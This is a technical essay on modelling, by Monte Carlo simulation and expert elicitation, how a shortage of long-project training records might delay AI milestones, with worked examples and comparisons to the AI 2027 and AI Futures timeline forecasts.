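Every quantity in the formula for human records is uncertain, some by a factor of a thousand. Choosing the most pessimistic value for each can give a delay of centuries, while choosing the most optimistic can give less than a day. Both results are very unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation draws the inputs at random many times, so these extreme combinations appear only as often as the ranges imply.

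The 2025 critique of AI 2027 came with a simulation of this kind, meant to answer five questions. The answer to each affects a different part of the calculation.

| Question | Where the answer enters the calculation |
|---|---|
| Can developers assemble records from files that companies already hold? | Number of records still to collect |
| How many records does a model need, and will better algorithms reduce the number? | Number needed, before and after savings |
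| Would records from mediocre companies or failed projects be good enough? | Share of collected records that are usable |
| Will the milestones after the superhuman coder need even longer records? | A separate run with a longer minimum recording time |
| Do records of coding projects help with office work or science? | A separate run for each field |

The critique describes its inputs as rough estimates, so they deserve less weight than answers from a panel of experts would. It gives the overall result, but the variables and their default values are in a separate post. Readers need to know the inputs to judge such a result, and building a small simulation is the easiest way to see why.

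### Three inputs

The simplest useful version has three inputs:

collection time = *N* / (*Y* × *s*).

*N* is the number of usable project records a developer would need without any substitutes or savings. *Y* is the number of usable records that people can deliver in a year, and *s* is the factor by which substitutes, transfer and better algorithms reduce the need. In the notation of the previous section,

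*s* = *M* / ((1 − τ) × (*c* / *F*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *c*) / *F*<sub>u</sub>)).

Drawing those five quantities separately would give the model seven inputs. An estimator would then have to consider 21 pairs of inputs that might be correlated, compared with three pairs in the short version, and few people have a considered opinion about that many correlations.

### Asking experts for ranges

No dataset contains the value of *N*, so someone has to estimate it by judgment. Researchers call the methods for doing this expert elicitation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces many of them to the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback in between. It also notes that expert elicitation is standard in high-stakes fields, including nuclear regulation.

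One modern version is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much AI could help criminals attack computer systems. Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses the estimates, the experts revise their own, and the researchers combine the revised estimates.

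The experts don't have to agree. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Clear wording matters for *N* because experts may have records of very different lengths in mind.

For each input, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), letting experts choose their own bounds and confidence level reduces biases in their estimates.

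The estimator then has to convert the answers to a common confidence level, such as 90%. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that *N* lies between 1,000 and 1 million. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is 1.59 times as wide on that scale, running from about 130 to 7.6 million. Treating the original bounds as a 90% range would make the expert look much more certain than they are.

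Experts also tend to give too much weight to what they have heard about recently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a recent, high-profile system failure. For a data shortage, the suspension of Meta's recording programme could similarly make experts too pessimistic about *Y*. Murray and colleagues try to limit such errors by giving experts calibration exercises and having skilled forecasters question them about their reasons.

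They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They altered three estimates, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer only that some values might be false. In one case they raised the chance that attackers could run their own programs on a small company's computers from 50% to 85%. The reviewer thought this was probably too high and suggested 60%. A reviewer who expects false values will look harder than usual, but the test takes little effort and would work as well for a model of data shortages.

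The main drawback of elicitation is the effort it takes. One model of ransomware attacks required 50 estimates from each expert, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the process takes weeks or months. The three-input data model takes much less effort, with 12 numbers per expert in each round. Finding the experts may be harder, because they need to understand both how models learn and how companies collect data.

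*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes interest in using language models in place of experts, and concern that this hasn't been validated. Murray and colleagues tried the approach by giving a language model five invented professional profiles and averaging the answers. Estimates based on two similar tests of AI skill differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. The simulated experts were much more pessimistic than the human ones about how useful AI would be to attackers. All five profiles used the same model, with the same training data, so their answers shouldn't count as five independent opinions.

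### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert's 90% range for *N* is 100 to 10,000, and another's is 10,000 to 1 million. Averaging the bounds on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000. On that scale, the combined range has its midpoint at 10,000, which is at the edge of both experts' ranges, and it is no wider than either of them. It therefore doesn't reflect the experts' disagreement.

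The simulation preserves the experts' disagreement by using a mixture of their distributions. In each draw, it picks one expert at random and samples from that expert's distribution. The combined 90% range is about 170 to 600,000.

Murray and colleagues use mixtures and take all the inputs in a draw from the same expert. This matters because an expert's answers depend on each other. Suppose one expert thinks a model needs a million records (*N*) and that *s* is 100, while another thinks it needs 20,000 records and that *s* is 2. Both therefore expect people to have to make 10,000 records. If the simulation took *N* from one and *s* from the other, its estimate would be 500,000 or 200 records, which neither expert believes.

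The estimator also has to decide how much weight to give each expert. Murray and colleagues weight them equally. Another approach gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions with known answers, though few such questions resemble estimating how many project records a future model will need. AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, combines methods as well as people's judgments. In its August 2026 update, each forecaster weights three ways of estimating when coding will be automated, and the model combines them into one forecast.

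It can be better not to pool forecasts, because a pooled median hides how much the forecasters disagree. Lifland and Jurkovic worked on the same forecast but report their estimates separately. In April 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's estimate was a month and a half, about 80 times shorter.

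### A worked example

The following ranges are invented, although the earlier sections suggest their rough size.

| Input | 90% range | Median | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, records needed | 1,000 to 1 million | 31,623 | 2.10 |
| *Y*, records per year | 3,000 to 30,000 | 9,487 | 0.70 |
| *s*, reduction factor | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 1.03 |

The range for *N* is ten times higher than the earlier range of 100 to 100,000 because the earlier range partly assumed that models already know the steps of a project, which *s* accounts for here. The range for *Y* corresponds to 3,000 to 30,000 people who each complete two six-month projects a year, with half of the projects usable. For *s*, the substitutes in the earlier example reduced 100,000 records to 17,333, a factor of 5.8. A transfer fraction of one half and a threefold gain in sample efficiency would raise that factor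 to 35, but the range for *s* stops at 30 because these benefits partly overlap.

Each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is the geometric mean of the two bounds. Lifland and Jurkovic use the same distribution for most of the gaps between current AI and the superhuman coder. For instance, Lifland's 80% range for the time AI needs to learn to handle complex codebases is half a month to 18 months, so the median is three months.

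The choice of distribution matters when a range covers several orders of magnitude. An ordinary bell curve with the same 90% range for *N* would have its centre at about 500,000 and would give a negative number of records in nearly 5% of draws. Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution for quantities like this. It has a lower limit, an upper limit and a most likely value, and its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

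If someone set the limits at 1,000 and 1 million and the most likely value at 30,000, the mean would be about 187,000 and half of the draws would exceed about 150,000. That would probably surprise a person whose best guess was 30,000. Murray and colleagues adjust the limits to fit each expert's confidence, but the distribution still works best for quantities uncertain by a factor of two or three.

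To make one draw, the computer picks three random numbers from a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are 0.5 for *N*, −1 for *Y* and 0.3 for *s*. Each number shows how many standard deviations to move from the median on the logarithmic scale:

*N* = 31,623 × e<sup>0.5 × 2.10</sup>, or about 90,000

*Y* = 9,487 × e<sup>−1 × 0.70</sup>, or about 4,700

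*s* = 5.5 × e<sup>0.3 × 1.03</sup>, or about 7.5.

The collection time in this draw is 90,000 / (4,700 × 7.5), or 2.6 years. The computer makes 10,000 such draws and sorts the results. The 5,000th result is the median, and the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% range.

### Deriving the result by hand

With only three independent lognormal inputs, we can work out the answer without a computer. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction:

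ln(time) = ln *N* − ln *Y* − ln *s*.

The difference of independent bell curves is another bell curve, so the collection time is also lognormal. Its median comes from the medians of the inputs:

31,623 / (9,487 × 5.5) = 0.61 years, or about seven months.

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre. The standard deviation of ln *N* is therefore ln(1,000,000 / 1,000) / (2 × 1.645) = 2.10, and the same calculation gives the other two values in the table. When inputs are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up, even if the formula subtracts the inputs:

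σ² = 4.41 + 0.49 + 1.07 = 5.97, and so σ = 2.44.

The 90% range for the delay is four days to 34 years. These limits are the median divided and multiplied by e<sup>1.645 × 2.44</sup>, which is about 56. On the logarithmic scale, one year is 0.20 standard deviations above the median and ten years is 1.15 above it. Under a normal distribution, 42% of draws therefore exceed one year and 13% exceed ten.

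The range is extremely wide, but narrower than the one from combining the bounds. Combining the pessimistic ends of all three inputs gives a delay of 333 years, and combining the optimistic ends gives less than half a day. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at or beyond their pessimistic ends is one in 8,000.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e<sup>σ²/2</sup>. Here that is 0.61 × e<sup>2.98</sup>, or about 12 years, 20 times the median. The longest 5% of draws account for 79% of the mean, and only 11% of draws are longer than the mean. Reporting only the mean would therefore be very misleading about the usual delay, while reporting only the median of seven months would hide a one-in-eight chance of more than a decade. It is better to report several percentiles, along with the chance of exceeding delays that matter to the reader.

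The critique's range of a few years to several decades falls in the upper part of this distribution. About a quarter of the draws exceed three years, and about 8% exceed 20. If these invented inputs were right, a delay in the critique's range would be possible but not typical.

The lognormal distribution for *s* also puts 5% of draws below 1, which would mean that substitutes increase the need for human records. This is unrealistic because a developer could leave out substitutes that do harm. Replacing those values with 1 lowers the mean delay from 12 years to 10.7 and barely changes the median.

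### Inputs that move together

The example assumes that *N* and *s* are independent, but they probably aren't. *N* might be large because a model needs thousands of similar examples of every routine step. Examples of routine steps are also the easiest to replace with synthetic data, so *s* would be large too. But *N* might instead be large because good work is hard to recognise, and developers need many records to show what it looks like. They would then have no reliable way to check synthetic records, so *s* would be small.

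To give the two inputs a correlation of ρ, the computer draws two independent numbers *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> from the standard bell curve. It uses *z*<sub>1</sub> for ln *N* and

ρ × *z*<sub>1</sub> + √(1 − ρ²) × *z*<sub>2</sub>

for ln *s*. With a correlation of 0.5, the second number is 0.5 × *z*<sub>1</sub> + 0.87 × *z*<sub>2</sub>. The range of each input stays the same, and only the combinations change.

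The formula for the variance then has an extra term:

σ² = 5.97 − 2 × ρ × 2.10 × 1.03.

A correlation of 0.5 reduces σ² to 3.80 and σ to 1.95. The table also shows a correlation of −0.5.

| Correlation between ln *N* and ln *s* | Median | Mean | 90% range | Over 1 year | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 years | 4 years | 9 days to 15 years | 40% | 8% |
| 0 | 0.6 years | 12 years | 4 days to 34 years | 42% | 13% |
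| −0.5 | 0.6 years | 36 years | 2 days to 66 years | 43% | 16% |

The median is the same in every row, but the mean differs ninefold between the top and bottom rows. Anyone estimating the chance of a very long delay therefore has to consider correlation, even though there is less evidence about it than about the inputs. One way to choose a value for the correlation is to ask experts a conditional question, such as what *s* would be if *N* were a million.

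A positive correlation between inputs can narrow or widen the range of results, depending on how the model combines them. The data model divides *N* by *s*, so large values of the two partly cancel, which narrows the range. Lifland and Jurkovic also draw their inputs with a positive correlation, because the difficulties of different capabilities are probably related. But their model adds up the times needed to close several gaps, so the range widens when long times coincide.

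A simpler way to build in correlation is to use the same draw in several places. Denain and Wu did this when they estimated how much AI companies spend on final training runs. In each of 50,000 draws, they chose one price for an hour of computing and applied it to every model, because they thought prices depended mostly on the market. Drawing a separate price for each model would have let high and low prices cancel out, understating the uncertainty in the total.

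The same choice matters for a milestone that covers several fields. Suppose that automating most office work requires records from ten occupations, and that the collection time for each has the distribution in the example. If the ten times are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one exceeds ten years. If the same draw applies to all of them, the chance is 13%. The real chance is probably in between, because a better learning algorithm would help in every occupation, while access to private records differs by industry.

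### What more draws can't fix

With 10,000 draws, the random error in most of the results is small. The standard error of the 42% chance that the delay exceeds one year is half a percentage point, and the standard error of the median is about 3%, or a week. Quadrupling the number of draws halves these errors.

The mean is an exception because it depends heavily on a few extreme draws. Its standard error is about 2.4 years after 10,000 draws, so two people who run the same model could easily get averages of 10 and 14 years. A million draws would reduce the error to about three months. The mean's instability is another reason to prefer percentiles.

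Running more draws brings the result closer to what the chosen ranges imply, but it doesn't show whether those ranges are right. If the right range for *N* is 100 to 100,000 instead of 1,000 to 1 million, the median collection time falls from seven months to three weeks, and the chance of exceeding one year falls from 42% to 13%.

A simulation's code can also contain errors, which more draws won't remove. The code for Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast left out a subtraction when it estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In one example, it gave a 3.06-fold speed-up at the halfway point instead of 1.87-fold. The error moved the model's median date by about nine months. Comparing a simulation with a version simple enough to solve by hand, like the one above, is a good way to catch such errors.

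Other mistakes come from what a model leaves out. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, forecasters at the company FutureSearch warn that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this. In April 2025, one of their models gave Lifland a median of 2028 and Jurkovic a median of 2027, but their overall forecasts were 2030 and 2028. In December 2025, they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. So does any simulation of a data shortage, since every range in it is somebody's judgement.

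Uncertainty about the inputs affects the estimated delay much more than chance events during data collection do. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that separates the two, with an outer loop for unknown quantities and an inner loop for chance events. They leave it out to keep their model simple, and it would add little here. If 20,000 people each finish a project and each project has an independent 50% chance of being usable, chance typically changes the number of usable records by less than 1%. But some failures affect everybody at once, as when Meta suspended its whole recording programme. The estimator has to include those failures in the range for *Y* or simulate them as separate events.

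### Adding a minimum recording time

The formula can give a collection time of four days, so the simulation should extend each draw to a whole number of six-month rounds, as in the earlier estimates. The 47% of draws that are shorter than six months then become exactly six months. The 5th percentile rises from four days to six months and the median from seven months to one year, but the long delays hardly change.

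The first round might also fail, as Tom Reed predicted to Transformer. A simulation can draw the number of failed rounds before the first successful one and add six months for each. If each round independently has a one-in-three chance of failing, the failures add three months on average.

The minimum matters much more for milestones that need longer records. A superhuman AI researcher, the milestone after the superhuman coder, might have to work with 10 to 100 times as much material, a possibility raised in the critique. If that meant projects ten times as long, one round of recording would take five years however many people took part. This is a reason to draw the necessary length of a record as well as the number of records. But more material may not mean longer projects, because a researcher might instead oversee more projects at the same time.

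### Adding a chance of no shortage

All the versions so far assume that developers need new records of long projects. The growth of METR's time horizons is evidence that they might not. The simplest way to include this possibility is to give it a probability *q*. In each draw, there is no shortage with probability *q*, and the collection time is zero. Otherwise, the computer draws the collection time as before.

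The table uses an invented value of 40% for *q*.

| Version | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Over 1 year | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 7 months | 12 years | 34 years | 42% | 13% |
| Whole six-month rounds | 1 year | 12 years | 34 years | 42% | 13% |
| Six-month rounds and a 40% chance of no shortage | 6 months | 7 years | 18 years | 25% | 8% |

If *q* were above 50%, the median delay would be zero, however long the delays in the other draws were. Two forecasters who agree about everything except *q* can therefore report very different medians, so they should publish *q* separately.

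This probability must not repeat what the other inputs already cover. For example, a draw of *N* = 1,000 with *s* = 30 already leaves only 33 records to collect, which is almost the same as no shortage. The estimator should reserve *q* for reasons that *N* and *s* don't represent, such as companies already having the records, or long records turning out to be unnecessary. *q* also needs a separate value for each of the three phases that Davidson distinguishes in his Forethought article. Coding records that AI companies already have might prevent a shortage before AI matches people at research, but not during broad deployment.

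The results in the table are collection times, so the simulation still has to apply the delay formula to each draw. If the compute and algorithms need another two years, only 19% of draws in the last version would still have any delay, although the average delay would be more than six years because a few delays are very long. A full simulation would also draw the two-year figure at random. That draw should be correlated with the others, because the algorithms still needed for the milestone may include one that learns from fewer records.

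## Moving from a delay to a forecast date

A collection effort that takes five years doesn't make a milestone five years late. Suppose that everything else the milestone needs will be ready in four years. If developers start collecting now, the records arrive one year after everything else, so the delay is one year. If they start only when everything else is ready, the delay is the full five years. With a collection time of *K* years, a start *w* years from now and everything else ready in *L* years, the earlier delay formula becomes

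delay = max(0, *w* + *K* − *L*).

Once the records are the last input to arrive, each year that developers wait before starting to collect them adds a year to the delay. Developers may still have good reasons to wait. They often can't tell which records a model lacks until they have one that does most of a job and fails at the rest, and a company that recorded thousands of engineers too early might have recorded the wrong things. Companies already collect some kinds of record and haven't begun on others, so a single value of *w* is a simplification.

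The basic version of the simulation in the previous section gave a median collection time of seven months and a 5% chance that collection would take more than 34 years. The table converts these times into delays, assuming collection starts now.

| Years until everything else is ready | Draws with any delay | Median delay in those draws | Draws with a delay over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7 months | 19% |
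| 1 | 42% | 3.4 years | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 6.7 years | 15% |
| 5 | 19% | 9.5 years | 13% |

A three-year lead removes most of the short delays but few of the long ones. A delay is then fairly unlikely, but if one happens, it will probably last for years.

### What a trend already contains

Most baseline forecasts extend a trend in past progress. Data was scarce in the past too, and companies worked hard to get more of it, so the trend already includes the effects of both. A forecaster should add a delay only if the shortage will slow progress more than it did over the period the trend covers.

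Suppose that time horizons have doubled every four months, and would have doubled every three and a half months with unlimited data. Going from a working week to ten years takes about nine doublings, which is 36 months on the trend and would have been 31.5 months with unlimited data. If the shortage gets worse and each doubling takes five months, the same growth takes 45 months. The shortage then delays this growth by 13.5 months, but the trend already includes 4.5 of those, so the forecaster should add only nine months to the date the trend gives. If the shortage stays as bad as it was, the forecaster should leave that date unchanged.

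The trend also depends on the effort companies put into data. If they sustained the trend by spending more on data every year, it will continue only if that spending keeps growing or each dollar buys more. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trend came from rising effort.

Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at AI Futures, applies similar reasoning to another possible obstacle, which he calls "epistemics and alignment". Such problems have already made AI less useful to programmers, so the trend in usefulness should reflect them. He adds that the trend could still slow if companies can't improve these qualities as quickly as technical skill, and AI needs both.

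For data, this reasoning matters most when the shortage is of a new kind. Models have learned to do tasks of up to about a week without any known collection of records from six-month projects, so the past trend is little help in estimating how a lack of such records would affect longer projects. The trend does reflect some of the effect of a shortage of ordinary web text, because developers have worked around limited good text for years.

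### How the AI 2027 forecasters reach a date

In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the overall timeline of the scenario AI 2027 was similar to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. The scenario didn't take its dates directly from a model. The timelines model published with it was a separate attempt to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

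One of the model's methods started from METR's time horizons, as did the later versions up to early 2026. The forecasters extend the trend, guess which horizon would be long enough for the milestone, and find the date when the trend reaches it. They then adjust for changes that a straight line leaves out. Compute and the research workforce may grow more slowly, while AI may speed up research. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

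The December 2025 version connects these steps through effective compute, which is the amount of training compute a developer would need to match a model's performance using today's methods. The extrapolated horizon determines how much effective compute is needed to reach the forecast's milestone, the Automated Coder, and a simulation projects when developers will have that much. The forecasters define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

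AI Futures Project lists data among the inputs whose growth may slow, but its model has no separate variable for data. Lifland explains that the model implicitly assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen his timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. In December 2025, he put his median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for data bottlenecks. He doesn't say how much of that year and a half is for data. Because his date already includes some allowance for data, adding a separate data delay to it would count part of that delay twice. Adding the delay to the model's date instead would avoid this particular overlap.

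In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 as they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

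In August, AI Futures reported slightly earlier dates again and added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for that part, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

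Halstead, who joined the forecasts with this update, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. The model gave 70% with his inputs, but he thought that was too confident. Lifland still listed data bottlenecks among the main reasons to expect a later date than the model's.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Under that assumption, they cover a shortage of suitable records but perhaps not delays caused by privacy law or by employees who refuse to be recorded. A forecaster who wants a calendar date would have to add such delays separately.

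### Where a data term would enter

A general shortage of good data would slow the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI's economic model GATE already reflects this by counting higher-quality data, along with better algorithms, as part of software efficiency. In Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, the shortage would lengthen the doubling time. If it rose from five months to six, the Automated Coder would arrive about four months later. Other models would need a new variable. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes human labour and compute as inputs.

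Slower growth is a poor way to represent the lack of one kind of record. If a model can't learn to run long projects without such records, it may keep improving at shorter tasks at the usual pace and still not reach the milestone. Simulating the two dates in the delay formula separately is better.

The delay depends on the baseline forecast. Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 leaves about a year and a half for data collection after the end of 2026, and Lifland's of mid-2030 leaves three and a half years. With the simulation's invented inputs, the chance of any delay is 36% for the first date and 24% for the second. A data shortage is more likely to delay the milestone if the baseline date is early, because developers would have less time to fix it.

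### Why medians don't add up

A forecaster might take a median date from one model, a median delay from another, and add them. This can be badly wrong. Suppose that everything except the records will be ready in 2028, 2030 or 2036, with equal probability. The records will be ready in 2027 with a 60% chance and in 2035 with a 40% chance, regardless of the other date. The milestone arrives on the later date:

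| Arrival | Probability | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2035 | 27% | 67% |
| 2036 | 33% | 100% |

Accounting for the data shortage moves the median forecast date from 2030 to 2035. Adding the median or average delay to the baseline median doesn't give this result. The median delay is zero, because the shortage causes no delay in 73% of cases, and the average delay is 1.6 years.

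Real forecasts are also lopsided. Lifland's distribution in December 2025 had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085, so the gap above the median is about ten times the gap below it. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures attributes the long tail partly to slower growth in compute and human labour in later years. In draws with late dates, developers have decades to collect records, so a data shortage rarely adds any delay. A shortage affects the early draws more, so it tends to move the early percentiles proportionally more than the late ones.

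The same problem appears in the model of the software intelligence explosion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). In this model, an explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways. It must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it must do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Each kind of improvement has a score, and both scores must exceed 1. The median scores are both above 1, at 2.01 and 1.07, but the median of the lower score in each draw is 0.99, just below the threshold.

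Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's draws, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. His inputs are labour and compute. If an explosion also required enough data, and that third condition held independently in 80% of draws, the share would fall to 39%.

### When one input holds back the others

How much a data shortage matters also depends on whether better algorithms can make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues examine this in a model where algorithms, training compute and data together produce AI capabilities, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

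Inputs are complements when each is of little use without the others. The paper doesn't commit to one formula for combining them, but a simple example without compute shows the effect of complementarity. *A* is the level of the algorithms and *D* is the amount of data, and both start at 1. The table shows capability under three formulas as algorithms improve and data stays fixed.

| Algorithms | Complements, 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*D*) | Intermediate case, √(*A* × *D*) | Perfect substitutes, (*A* + *D*) / 2 |
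|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 50.5 |

If algorithms and data are complements, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms only doubles capability, and no further improvement can raise it above twice its starting level. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.09% once algorithms are ten times better. The feedback loop weakens because better algorithms no longer produce much better AI.

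Cunningham and colleagues cite opposing views on whether this will happen. One is that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data, in which case data shouldn't become a bottleneck. The other, like Patel's, is that data accounts for most of what looks like algorithmic progress. If so, a forecast that extends the algorithmic trend implicitly assumes that data will keep improving.

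Their rough calibration can be used to estimate how a data shortage would affect the chance of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without more people or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. The 15% is 1 divided by 6.5, their estimate of how strongly capabilities respond to algorithms. They don't include a data shortage in this calculation, but if a shortage halved that response to 3.25, the threshold would rise to 31%.

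More data can also help AI progress accelerate. More capable AI brings in more revenue, companies spend some of it on data, and the data makes the AI more capable. Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in other work.

### What a compute slowdown shows about delays

No comparable study turns a data shortage into dates, but one does this for compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that training compute and algorithms determine the horizon, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. From this they derive

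future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too, so the same slowdown delays distant milestones more. For example, if the horizon doubles every seven months and compute growth halves after the fourth doubling, each later doubling takes 14 months. A milestone nine doublings away then arrives 35 months late because five of its doublings are slowed, while a milestone six doublings away has only two slowed doublings and arrives 14 months late.

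Whitfill and colleagues apply the formula to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the date is seven years later than extending the trend would give, because the 80% horizon is shorter today and more of its growth falls in the slow period.

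These delays depend heavily on the assumptions. The researchers tested the assumptions on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes that use the same algorithms. Horizons rose fairly steadily with compute across about four orders of magnitude, but flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

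The forecast dates are already outdated. Whitfill and colleagues expected a one-month horizon in 2029 even without a slowdown. At the pace reported in November 2026, a horizon of one working week that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month in mid-2027. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

A forecaster can still use the method for data by first using scaling laws to convert the shortage into lost compute. In the earlier example, a shortage of text required 1.7 times the planned compute, a one-time loss of about four months. If the shortage instead worsened so that the compute required rose by another factor of 1.7 every year, fivefold annual growth in compute would amount to 2.9-fold growth in useful compute, which is about a third slower on a logarithmic scale. Nine doublings that would have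 taken four months each, or 36 months in total, would then take 54 months, a delay of a year and a half.

That is probably too long, because a text shortage mainly affects large training runs. Researchers can reuse the same text in their experiments and keep finding better algorithms. With the paper's estimate of how much experiments contribute, horizon growth would fall by only about a sixth, and the delay would be seven months. But this calculation applies only to text that more compute can replace, not to missing workflow records.

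### When AI speeds up data collection

All these estimates treat the speed of collection as fixed, but AI may help to build practice tasks, check records and reconstruct finished projects. If the speed of collection doubles every *d* years, work that would take *K* years at today's speed takes

ln(1 + *gK*) / *g* years, where *g* = ln 2 / *d*.

The table applies this to three collection times, the longest being the simulation's 95th percentile.

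| Time at today's speed | Speed doubles every four years | Every two years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 34 years | 11.1 years | 7.3 years | 4.6 years |

The speed-up shortens long data collections the most, because most of their work happens after AI has become more helpful. In the opening example, everything else is ready in four years, so even the slowest speed-up removes the one-year delay. Starting late also adds less delay. If the speed doubles every year, it is 16 times as high after four years, so the five years of work would take less than four months if started then.

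Long projects still have a minimum recording time, though. AI can raise the share of usable records and reduce the time reviewers need, but it can't make a customer respond sooner. If the last of the five years of work can't be sped up, the total with yearly doubling is 2.9 years instead of 2.2. Building practice tasks for coding is easier to speed up because it is mostly software work.

The shortage can also slow the collection of new records by slowing progress in the AI that helps collect them. If AI improves only half as fast while records are missing, the speed of collection might double every two years instead of every year, and the five years of work would again take 2.9 years. A simulation can capture this by updating the number of records each month, then the level of AI those records allow, and then the speed at which AI helps collect more.

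Adding this speed-up to an existing timelines model again risks double counting. In the AI Futures model, AI accelerates algorithmic progress and data progress stays proportional to it, so the model already includes faster data progress. The forecast needs adjusting only if AI speeds up data progress by more or less than it speeds up algorithmic progress. For example, if AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research but speeds up data collection by only 50%, the milestone may come later than the model predicts, even though data is arriving faster than before.

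## Checking the model

Most inputs to a delay model are guesses, so an estimator should use sensitivity analysis to find out which ones the result depends on.

### Which input matters most

In the worked example, the collection time is *N* / (*Y* × *s*), and the variance of its logarithm is 5.97. The number of records needed, *N*, accounts for 4.41 of this (74%). The reduction factor, *s*, accounts for 1.07 (18%), and the number of records people deliver in a year, *Y*, accounts for 0.49 (8%).

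The table adds two other ways to compare the inputs. The third column shows how the collection time changes when one input moves across its 90% range and the others stay at their medians. The last column shows how uncertain the collection time would still be if that input were known to equal its median. The current 90% range for the collection time is four days to 34 years.

| Input | Share of variance | Collection time across the input's range | 90% range once the input is known |
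|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, records needed | 74% | 1 week to 19 years | 4 weeks to 4.7 years |
| *s*, reduction factor | 18% | 6 weeks to 3.3 years | 6 days to 23 years |
| *Y*, records per year | 8% | 10 weeks to 1.9 years | 5 days to 29 years |

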